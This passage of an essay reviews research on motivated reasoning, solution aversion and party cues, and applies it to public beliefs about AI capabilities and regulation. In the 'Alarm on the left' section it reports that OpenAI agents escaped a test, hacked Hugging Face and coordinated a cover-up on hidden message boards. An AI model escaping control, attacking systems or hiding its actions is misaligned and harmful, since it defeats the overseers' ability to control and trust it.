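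Some accounts give other percentages. The Bangor Daily News (2014) reports that 17% of Republicans agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, when the remedy was regulation, and 64% when it was the free market. These figures probably come from a different question in the same experiment, about agreement with the panel rather than participants' own temperature estimates, but the gap is large on both questions.

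The estimate is also imprecise. If half the participants were Republicans, only about 30 to 47 Republicans saw each version of the remedy. With 30 in each group, a measured gap of 33 points is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. The researchers called for larger studies.

Republicans predicted more warming after reading about green technology, and the direction of this result is harder to explain away. Participants were estimating a future temperature, so a Republican who thought the technology would work could reasonably have predicted less warming.

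Another experiment was about air pollution that harms the lungs, and the remaining study was correlational. Campbell and Kay concluded from the three environmental studies that Republicans' scepticism may come partly from a conflict between their values and the remedies people usually discuss. Opposition to regulation seemed to matter more than any difference in how much the two parties feared climate change.

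The crime experiment tested whether liberals do the same thing. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen when the proposal was to loosen the laws. Of the four studies, this one is the closest to the question about AI, because it sorted people by their view of a policy and measured their belief about a fact.

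Campbell told VICE News that the effect comes from personal ideology and has nothing to do with belonging to a group. The gun-control result supports him, but the climate experiment divided people by party, so party loyalty could explain some of its result.

### Later tests and failed replications

No published study seems to have repeated the climate experiment exactly with a much larger sample. The nearest test by other climate researchers is an experiment by Dan Kahan and others, which Druckman and McGrath describe. People who favoured free markets found evidence of climate change more credible if they had read about geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate by technical means) as a remedy.

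Results for COVID-19 were less consistent. *Not My Pandemic* reports an experiment from September 2020 with 438 Americans, split almost evenly between the parties. Each person watched a one-minute video that presented either strict government measures or market competition as the way to deal with the pandemic. Both videos ended with the same expert forecast of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for both scenarios.

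Across the whole sample, the video made no significant difference to the estimates. Conservatives expected more deaths after the market video than after the government one, but only in the scenario where people followed the guidelines. When the researchers grouped participants by support for free markets instead, the effect appeared only in the other scenario. Two of the four comparisons therefore fit solution aversion, and the theory doesn't explain why it was those two.

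Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, studied issues on which liberals and conservatives did not already disagree. In four experiments, pairing such an issue with a liberal or a conservative solution made the two sides disagree about how important the issue was. The researchers found both solution aversion and its opposite, solution attraction, in which people exaggerate a problem because they like the solution. If solution attraction is common, supporters of AI regulation have as much reason as opponents to check their own beliefs for bias.

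However, these experiments measured how concerned people were about an issue and how much priority they thought it deserved. A person can reasonably give a problem lower priority if the only available remedy would make things worse, so these ratings are a less clean test than temperature estimates. Two of the three authors also ran the original studies, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

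Several related findings about messages designed to suit conservatives have not held up well. These messages change the values an appeal invokes or the comparison it makes, but not the proposed remedy. In one well-known study, conservatives became much more concerned about climate change after reading an appeal to protect their homeland. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, by Voit and others in 2026, and records it as a failure. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

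*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* retested the idea that people inclined to defend the existing social order will accept environmental action if it seems to be part of that order, and found limited and mixed support. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* describes two large replications of an earlier finding that the way a message uses time affects conservatives' environmentalism. The evidence was again limited and inconsistent.

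These failures are only indirect evidence against solution aversion. They come from the same kind of research, in which a small change of wording appears to greatly change conservatives' views on the environment, and larger samples have repeatedly shrunk or erased such effects. A true gap of 10 points between remedies therefore seems more likely than one of 33.

### Protecting a conclusion or distrusting a source

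Druckman and McGrath make a broader objection to the climate research. In the published version of their review, they conclude that the evidence fits two explanations equally well. People may reject climate findings to protect a conclusion, or they may want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

In one experiment, people read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message raised belief among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but well-informed Republicans did not change their views. They may have been defending what they already believed. They may also have known enough about climate scientists to have formed a low opinion of them, fairly or not, and so seen their agreement as poor evidence.

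Even people who move away from a message may be trying to be accurate. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight appeals in which a former congressman called for more government action on climate change. None raised support for action, and three lowered it. Druckman and McGrath suggest that readers who think a speaker is well informed but is addressing people with interests opposed to their own could sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker advises.

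Wanting to be accurate doesn't guarantee a correct belief. People are more inclined to believe in climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. A video promoting a conspiracy theory about climate science made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. In both cases, people were swayed by bad information even though they weren't favouring their own side.

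Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Campbell and Kay's experiments, which randomly assigned Republicans to read about one of two remedies. Earlier differences in trust therefore can't easily explain why the two groups disagreed. But the remedy itself may have changed how much people trusted the temperature forecast. Republicans who saw the forecast beside a carbon tax may have suspected that the forecasters wanted the tax. That would be the exception described above, and the experiment can't distinguish it from solution aversion.

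Bayes and Druckman (2021), in *Motivated reasoning and climate change*, say future research must identify when partisans are trying to reach a desired conclusion and when they are trying to be accurate. One way is to change people's goals directly. In an experiment on an American energy law, participants who had to justify their position judged the law by its content, whichever party had endorsed it. Participants without that requirement supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did.

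In a 2026 working paper, Bayes, Druckman and Molden consider whether extreme weather makes people care more about accuracy, since ignoring good information is more harmful when a flood or fire is close. They find little support for this so far. But people who believe extreme weather is harming them tend to favour measures to adapt to it, whether or not they have experienced any. If AI is similar, a serious accident might change which remedies people want without making them better judges of what models can do.

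### What solution aversion predicts for AI

If solution aversion applies to AI, people who oppose regulation should doubt a report of a dangerous capability more when the proposed remedy is a government licence than when it is voluntary testing or a technical fix. Supporters of regulation should also be more doubtful when they dislike the remedy. For example, they should be quicker to doubt a report that a model can find flaws in software if the report also recommends that developers release such models openly so that defenders can use them.

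No published experiment appears to test whether a proposed AI policy changes what people think AI can do. Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether governments or private firms had developed a proposal for AI rules, whether the rules were national or international, and whether they put safety or innovation first. They hypothesised, among other things, that people on the left would favour government rules more than people on the right. But they measured support for the proposals, not whether the proposals changed beliefs about AI's capabilities.

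Other research examines the reverse, how beliefs about AI's effects shape policy preferences. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's environmental impact. The account made them more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

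A direct test could use a real result, such as Epoch AI's finding that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. Researchers would ask participants for their views on regulation at least a week beforehand, so that those questions didn't influence their guesses. Participants would then read that the model had broken into "several" versions of the browser, followed by a randomly chosen remedy or no remedy, and guess how many versions it was. The attacks have already been built, so no remedy can change the number, and because the number is known, researchers could pay for accurate guesses.

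The table shows how we would expect solution aversion and solution attraction to change people's guesses, compared with those of people who read no remedy.

| Remedy in the text | Opponents of regulation | Supporters of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A government licence before release | Lower | The same or higher |
| Voluntary testing and automatic repairs by companies | The same or higher | The same or lower |
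| Fewer rules, so that American companies stay ahead of China | Higher | Lower |

Without the group that was given no remedy, researchers could compare only licensing with voluntary testing, and they would not know whether the unwelcome remedy had lowered people's guesses or the welcome one had raised them.

To separate distrust of the testers' motives from dislike of the remedy, half the participants would read that the testers recommend licensing, and the other half that an unconnected newspaper columnist does. If opponents of regulation doubt the finding only when the testers recommend licensing, they may be drawing a reasonable conclusion about the testers. If they doubt it just as much when the columnist does, dislike of licensing is a better explanation than suspicion of the testers. The researchers should also ask separately how much people trust the testers and how worried they are.

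Finding enough opponents of regulation would be a problem. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 65% preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. The group campaigns on the issue and chose the wording, so the poll may overstate support for regulation, but opponents are probably still a minority.

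Researchers would need about 30 opponents per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy's effect if it changed the share who guess at least six by 33 points, as in the climate experiment. For a 10-point change, they would need about 390 per group, or 780 to compare two remedies. If 22% of people qualify as opponents, that means screening about 3,500. The wording of the choice would also matter, because someone who counts as an opponent of one remedy may simply prefer another. In the same poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead.

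### Where AI differs from climate change

Climate science had a settled core when American opinion on the climate split. Polarisation has grown since the 1990s, according to *The ideological divide and climate change opinion*. In a 2010 Gallup survey, 74% of liberals but only 30% of conservatives agreed that the effects of global warming had already begun. Researchers can treat rejection of the settled core as an error and ask what caused it.

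People can check some claims about AI, such as whether a model proved a given theorem or broke into a given browser, but they can't check most forecasts, on which specialists disagree. Someone who doubts that AI will be able to run a laboratory by 2030 may do so because he dislikes regulation, but some well-informed researchers with no such dislike would agree with him. On Kunda's account, motives can therefore influence beliefs about AI forecasts more than they could beliefs about basic climate science.

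The American parties have not split over AI as they did over the climate. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in a June 2025 survey said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. They differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. AI therefore looks more like the issues Kafka and colleagues started with, on which the two sides agreed until someone proposed a remedy.

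The other difference is that opponents of AI rules can use a high estimate of AI's power to promise large benefits, while free-market conservatives had little to gain from believing that the planet would warm quickly. The Institute for Family Studies asked American voters whether they agreed with a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress, and 38% agreed while 18% disagreed.

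Rivalry with China offers another reason to rate AI highly. If AI will decide which country is stronger, rules that slow American companies look dangerous. But the same belief can support other restrictions. In a poll reported by TIME, 63% of voters and 73% of Republicans wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

A survey that asks an opponent of regulation only once how powerful AI is, without mentioning a remedy, could therefore get a low estimate if he is thinking of licensing and a high one if he is thinking of China.

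## Party cues and group loyalty

A person can also doubt a claim about AI because the people she likes and trusts doubt it, even if she has no remedy in mind. This is identity-protective cognition, which means judging facts in a way that keeps one in line with one's group. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that it often benefits the individual. One person's view of a technical question changes no policy, but she can lose her friends' trust over it.

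Suppose a teacher's opinion on whether AI models reason has a one in ten million chance of tipping a policy decision worth $10,000 to her. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent. If her friends despise AI companies and think only fools are impressed by chatbots, she could lose far more by telling them that models reason. Among AI enthusiasts, she would lose about as much by saying that models don't reason. She could keep her real opinion to herself, but a view is easier to defend year after year if she believes it.

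The incentives are different for people who act on their beliefs. A programmer who wrongly thinks that models can't write code wastes hours on work a model could do, whatever his friends think.

The teacher can agree with her group by following party cues, which are signals from a party, leader or trusted outlet about what people on her side believe. This takes no technical knowledge. But Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become markers of group membership. Americans don't split into opposing groups over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example. AI may not have been much of a marker in spring 2026 either, since it ranked only 29th among the issues Americans considered most important, according to a survey cited in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026).

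### Skin cream and gun control

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues showed each of 1,111 US adults a table of invented results. Some saw whether rashes got better or worse with a new skin cream. Others saw whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Hemesath and Tepe later adapted this kind of table for AI.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun-control problem in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without it and fell in 21. As in the parking-permit tables, the larger number is misleading, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without (84%). Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite answer.

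Most people (59%) chose the wrong answer. The researchers also tested participants' numeracy, meaning their skill with numbers and willingness to use it. Among people who got three numeracy questions right, those whose politics favoured the correct answer about gun control were 25 percentage points more likely to choose it than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. The gap was 45 points among people who got seven right. For skin cream, neither group showed a meaningful gap.

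The next table gives the advantage of high numeracy over low numeracy, in percentage points, when people read about gun control.

| Political outlook | Data show that the ban reduced crime | Data show that the ban increased crime |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 3 (±16) | 21 (±16) |

Numerate people had a clear advantage only when the correct answer suited their politics. They seem to have checked their first impressions only when those were unwelcome. If so, better reasoning skills can widen political disagreements about facts. But the crucial difference, between gaps of 45 and 25 points, is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points.

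Larger tests have mostly not found that numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, using the original numbers and five political topics. They first checked with one of the original researchers that their sample would be representative enough. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics.

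On gun control itself, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and about 2 points in the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the numeracy effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. Among the failures, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) still found that people's politics affected how they read the data. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no political bias at all when 1,114 people read tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

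Some of the bias in these experiments is also insincere. Khanna and Sood (2017) offered some participants a small payment for correctly reporting what a table showed, and part of the bias disappeared. Some of the unpaid participants had evidently understood the data but given an answer that suited their side.

Researchers also disagree about what the numeracy effect would mean if it were real. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* argues that it would show a motive to start reasoning but no motivated reasoning, since the people who do the sums do them properly. This seems too generous, because someone who checks only unwelcome results will end up with one-sided beliefs even if her arithmetic is always correct.

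Together, the experiments provide evidence of a modest political bias and little reason to think it is worse among people who are good with numbers. We can't tell from them whether the same is true of AI specialists, who are skilled and also have careers at stake.

### Loyalty or trust in one's own side

People who identify with a party may argue on its behalf because they want their side to win. People who have to argue for a conclusion tend to move towards believing it, as Little and Nunnari found with ballot propositions. This would explain why partisans' factual beliefs usually favour their own party, and why they accept even frightening claims that help its case. It would also explain why they give way when the facts are clear, since denying obvious facts is unlikely to persuade anyone.

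During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties and on the failure to find weapons of mass destruction, but Gaines and others (2007) reported that they still disagreed about whether the number was high and why no weapons had turned up. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a British survey that was under way when a video unexpectedly came out about Partygate, the scandal over parties in government offices during COVID-19 lockdowns. After the video, even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower. If partisans treat AI in the same way, they will accept the theorems it proves but argue over whether it understood them, as Kunda's account also suggests.

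The best reply to the group loyalty explanation is that people who want only the truth would also believe their own side more. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) starts from the idea that a sensible listener looks for competence and goodwill in a source. People who share her values are less likely to want to deceive her. They are also more likely to recommend policies she would favor, because which health policy is best, for example, depends partly on one's values. The more political a topic becomes, the more reason she has to suspect the other side of spin. If her own side's media are slanted, her beliefs will become slanted too, even if she has no wish to be loyal.

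The case for trusting sources who share one's politics is strongest where facts and values mix. If a left-wing reader agrees with a columnist about fair wages, that is some evidence that he won't simply repeat a company's advertising, though not that he knows what a language model can do. She may therefore reasonably trust him more than OpenAI's launch page, but their agreement gives her no reason to trust him over a computer-checked proof.

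Trust also doesn't easily explain the bias in the experiments with tables, because everyone saw the same numbers and had only to read them. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's existing beliefs about each topic, the political bias shrank only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Loyalty therefore probably explains some of the bias, while trust may explain much of what people believe about questions they can't check themselves.

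### The argument behind "stochastic parrots"

*The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, February 2026) quotes four left-leaning American publications that described AI in nearly the same way. *The Nation* wrote that AI knows things only in the way a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. *The New Republic* wrote that chatbots predict the next word and can't think or understand language, and *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* made similar claims. A social media post saying that ChatGPT only "autocompletes sentences" had more than 70,000 likes.

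Readers who trust these magazines get a party cue from them. But four quotations can't show how common the view was, and Kagan-Kans chose them to argue that the left was neglecting AI. He also names Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already warning about AI's dangers, as an obvious exception.

The writers could also have agreed because they found the same academic argument convincing. Kagan-Kans traces the view to a 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which other researchers have cited about 8,000 times. Bender and her coauthors argue that a language model learns which words tend to go together, but text alone doesn't connect the words to things in the world or to anything a speaker means. In their view, readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent sentences coming from a mind.

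Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. Its small talk is convincing, but then an islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

The 2021 paper also raised practical objections to ever larger models, which apply whether or not the models understand language. Such models are expensive, use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from internet text, and are trained on too much data for anyone to document properly.

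The argument about meaning was a serious scientific position when it appeared. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only about half of the researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could ever understand language. The argument has since become a worse guide to capability. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and reward them for answers that a program can check, so the models no longer learn only from which words go together. The octopus story also suggests that a system without understanding will fail at unfamiliar problems, but models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

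Bender can still argue that these systems don't understand what they write, which is a claim about reasoning in the strong sense. But a magazine that infers from this that AI can't learn or develop is making a forecast, and that forecast has matched events poorly.

### Alarm on the left

In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on hidden message boards. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), then published in *The Nation*, recounted these events and called for fear and aggressive regulation. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argued that a history of false alarms is no reason to ignore new evidence.

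Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules.

Other people on the left did not change their position. Phillips quotes the British author Richard Seymour, who called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna had likewise dismissed talk of human extinction as a scam. Critics who share their view call such talk "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it.

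People hostile to AI companies can therefore believe that AI can do little and accuse the companies of fraud, or believe that it can do a great deal and accuse them of recklessness. The new evidence is a better explanation than dislike for why more alarming articles appeared in September, and it is the one Futrelle and Phillips give. Dislike alone can't explain the timing, because left-wing writers already disliked the companies in February.

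Dislike of an AI company could still affect which evidence people find persuasive. The Hugging Face hack showed that AI was powerful and also embarrassed OpenAI, so a critic of the company could accept it as evidence without thinking any better of OpenAI. Mathematical proofs are a harder test of a critic's impartiality, because they show that AI is powerful while making its developers look good. A critic who accepts the hack as proof of ability but dismisses the theorems as publicity is probably judging the evidence partly by his dislike.

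It isn't clear that any individual changed his mind, since *The Nation* printed different writers. Futrelle also agrees with some of the earlier view, writing that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence and can't actually feel excitement, though they acted excited.

### Enthusiasm, denial and alarm on the right

The Trump administration treats AI as a source of national strength and has favoured deregulation and new infrastructure. By late September, *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) was describing a "developing right-wing consensus" that people who fear AI are foolish or worse. Day, a senior editor at *The American Conservative*, disagreed. He thinks the Hugging Face hack showed that agents can act in unintended ways and threaten the digital systems people depend on.

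Day's article also shows the kind of social pressure that Kahan and colleagues describe, although it didn't stop him from breaking with his side. He calls his agreement with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein an "embarrassing confession", and attacks Klein's record on other subjects before explaining why Klein is right about AI. He also says that he disagrees with his magazine's executive director.

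The claim that models don't think also has supporters on the right. In *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), published in spiked, a British online magazine usually placed on the libertarian right, Norman Lewis argues that even the most advanced models can't think or reason as humans do. He cites Bender's recent work with Nanna Inie on how to describe AI without making it sound human. But he uses the argument to reassure readers about the hacks, which he blames on human stupidity and perhaps poor software engineering and weak website security. He also grants that the machines have extraordinary computing power, so he mostly objects to calling what they do thought.

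Left-wing critics of AI companies and right-wing critics of panic about AI therefore both use the same academic argument. Accepting it is a poor sign of loyalty to either side, which is a good reason to judge it on its merits.

### Party gaps since 2021

The clearest recent change is in how Americans see AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper also reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. It writes that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% figure.

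A company's reputation is separate from beliefs about what its AI can do. Anthropic's models are about as strong as OpenAI's, but its reputation had a party gap of only one point. If OpenAI's gap came from different beliefs about AI capabilities, Anthropic should have had a similar one. Politics is a likelier reason, since Anthropic had refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

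When Pew Research Center first asked in 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it did. By June 2025, the two parties were about equally likely to say so. That year, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, but their answers probably depend on which party is in power.

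Beliefs about AI's economic effects already differed by party before Trump returned to office. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, conducted in November 2023 according to Caltech. The team asked, among other things, whether AI would replace workers or complement them, and sorted people into four groups by their answers (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Many people saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These beliefs lined up with existing party divisions and predicted support for policies that delay job losses.

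Beliefs about whether AI will replace workers are closer to capability beliefs than opinions about a company's reputation are, because an AI system has to be able to do a job before it can replace the person who does it. But an employer might replace people with a system that does the work badly, so the answers also reflect views of employers.

### Whether leaders spoke first

Dolan suggests that voters adopt their leaders' views on new technology, but a one-time survey can't show that. The results of Borwein and colleagues suggest that the party differences predate the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. However, leaders had already addressed AI before November 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety a few weeks earlier.

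For OpenAI's reputation, the order of events fits a party cue better. The partisan gap was almost zero in 2024 and large by 2026, after a Republican president had taken office and promoted AI. But polls two years apart can't show whether Republicans followed Trump or reacted to something else, and Democrats may have turned against OpenAI because it became more focused on profit.

The left-wing magazines didn't simply follow Sanders. He was warning about AI by December 2025, and two months later Kagan-Kans still described him as standing apart from the rest of the left. The articles by Futrelle and Phillips appeared only after the summer's hacks.

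On other issues, people more often follow their party than choose a party to fit their views. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* cites a 2009 finding by Matthew Levendusky that when people's position on an issue didn't match their party's, they changed their position in 53% of cases and their party in 28%. If AI becomes a bigger political issue, beliefs about what it can do could start to follow party loyalty in the same way.

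Onishi's method could test this if a survey about AI's capabilities was under way when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Within each party, researchers could compare people interviewed just before the announcement with people interviewed just after it. Members of both parties could read about the Hugging Face hack, but it is mainly Democrats who trust Sanders. If only Democrats' estimates of AI's capabilities rose after the announcement, they were probably responding to him and not to the hack.

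## Technical claims in the fights over regulation and open-weight models

Lawmakers hear many technical claims from AI companies, investors, campaign groups and professional critics. Unlike most people who repeat their party's view of AI, these sources often have money at stake.

A material interest (a stake in money, a job or influence) can distort what the public hears without anyone lying. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to testify about a technical question, and 50 of them sincerely hold a view that suits an industry. A trade association needs only five of those 50 to testify at a hearing. Lawmakers hear five honest experts agree, although 95% of the field thinks they are wrong.

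Money also influences which questions researchers study. A company could pay for ten careful studies of how AI helps people defend computer networks and none of how it helps attackers. Choosing which results to cite has a similar effect. If a model passes seven fair tests and fails three, a salesman can truthfully cite only the passes and a critic only the failures.

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, may be a sincere spokesman of this kind, someone the firm would not need to ask to lie. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he warned a US Senate forum that people who predict doom may overestimate AI's capabilities and bring about rules that stifle innovation. According to Fortune (2024), he was a particularly forceful voice among the investors who opposed SB 1047, a failed California bill that would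 have required safety tests for large models. In the podcast episode *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed Washington's move from talk of a pause to talk of winning a race. According to its description on Podfriend, the episode explains why open-source AI is "not just ideology, but business strategy".

Campaigners for regulation also help sympathetic people prepare speeches. A member of the House of Lords thanked ControlAI, which campaigns about the dangers of superintelligence, for its support in preparing a speech on the subject (text in Westminster Brief). In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and found that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House were prominent in attacks on AI safety advocates. He grants that many well-funded groups promote warnings about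 AI, and that some of the most active critics of safety advocates had no known industry ties. Because he searched for particular criticisms, his collection can't show how much scepticism about AI risk comes from the industry.

AI companies benefit from claims that their models are powerful when selling them, and from claims that the models are safe when lobbying. Alarming results bring safety groups attention and donations, while critics who write books and newsletters about AI's failings need failures to write about.

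### Investors and the "black box"

People who want AI safety rules often call models "black boxes", because nobody can follow the logic behind their answers. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It later told the British Parliament the same. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the full sentence and names some of the people who signed the statement to the president, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

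The claim was false, but it helped the case against regulating open models, since outsiders who understood a model could find its faults before it hurt anyone. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained every number in it. Developers of language models set up a training process that produces the numbers, and in almost all cases they don't know how those numbers give the model its abilities. Publishing the numbers lets more people examine them, but those people still have to work out what the numbers mean.

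Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" it and called it "clearly incorrect", though he said he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The website belongs to campaigners against superintelligence, who benefit if lawmakers think nobody understands AI. Casado and Carmack had no such motive, so their admissions are better evidence than the campaigners' criticism.

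Andreessen Horowitz could have made a weaker but true argument, that open weights let outsiders investigate how a model works. By December 2024 the research lab Transluce had investigated why Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses were unusually active, and in a Bible 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. This work explained one mistake in a small model, which is far less than solving the black-box problem.

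It isn't clear that the false sentence persuaded anyone. The House of Lords committee that received it called for a nuanced approach to open and closed models in its February 2024 report, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The committee also thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. Both conclusions suited investors. But the committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant for them, as SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) notes.

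Some critics make the opposite accusation. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the black box idea for "myth-making" that makes AI sound more mysterious than it is. It accepts that engineers lack precise control over the connections inside a model, but denies that this means nobody knows how the systems work. Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "how it works". Engineers know how training adjusts a model's numbers, but they mostly can't explain how the finished numbers produce a particular answer, which is what a safety inspector would want to know.

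### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It used four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move.

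On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Near that point, reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning.

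In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river without leaving anyone in unsafe company. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that with a boat for three, as in the larger versions, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had failed at something impossible. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The flaw doesn't explain every failure in Apple's test, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

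For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that models stopped because the list of moves was too long. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". He also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, since the solution is a standard exercise that models could have memorised. Lawsen also had to correct his paper, which first calculated that models ran out of space at about seven disks. The corrected limit was 12 or 13, well beyond the point where they failed.

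Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether length explained the failures by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled with about eight disks or more, so length alone can't be the reason.

Small slips are a better explanation. The table shows the chance that a model completes the puzzle without an error if it has a fixed probability of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
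|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | nearly 0% | 4% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the failures to an accumulation of small random errors, not a breakdown of reasoning. These errors add up as the puzzle grows, so a model whose ability never changes can appear to collapse. The paper found that results on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels fit this explanation.

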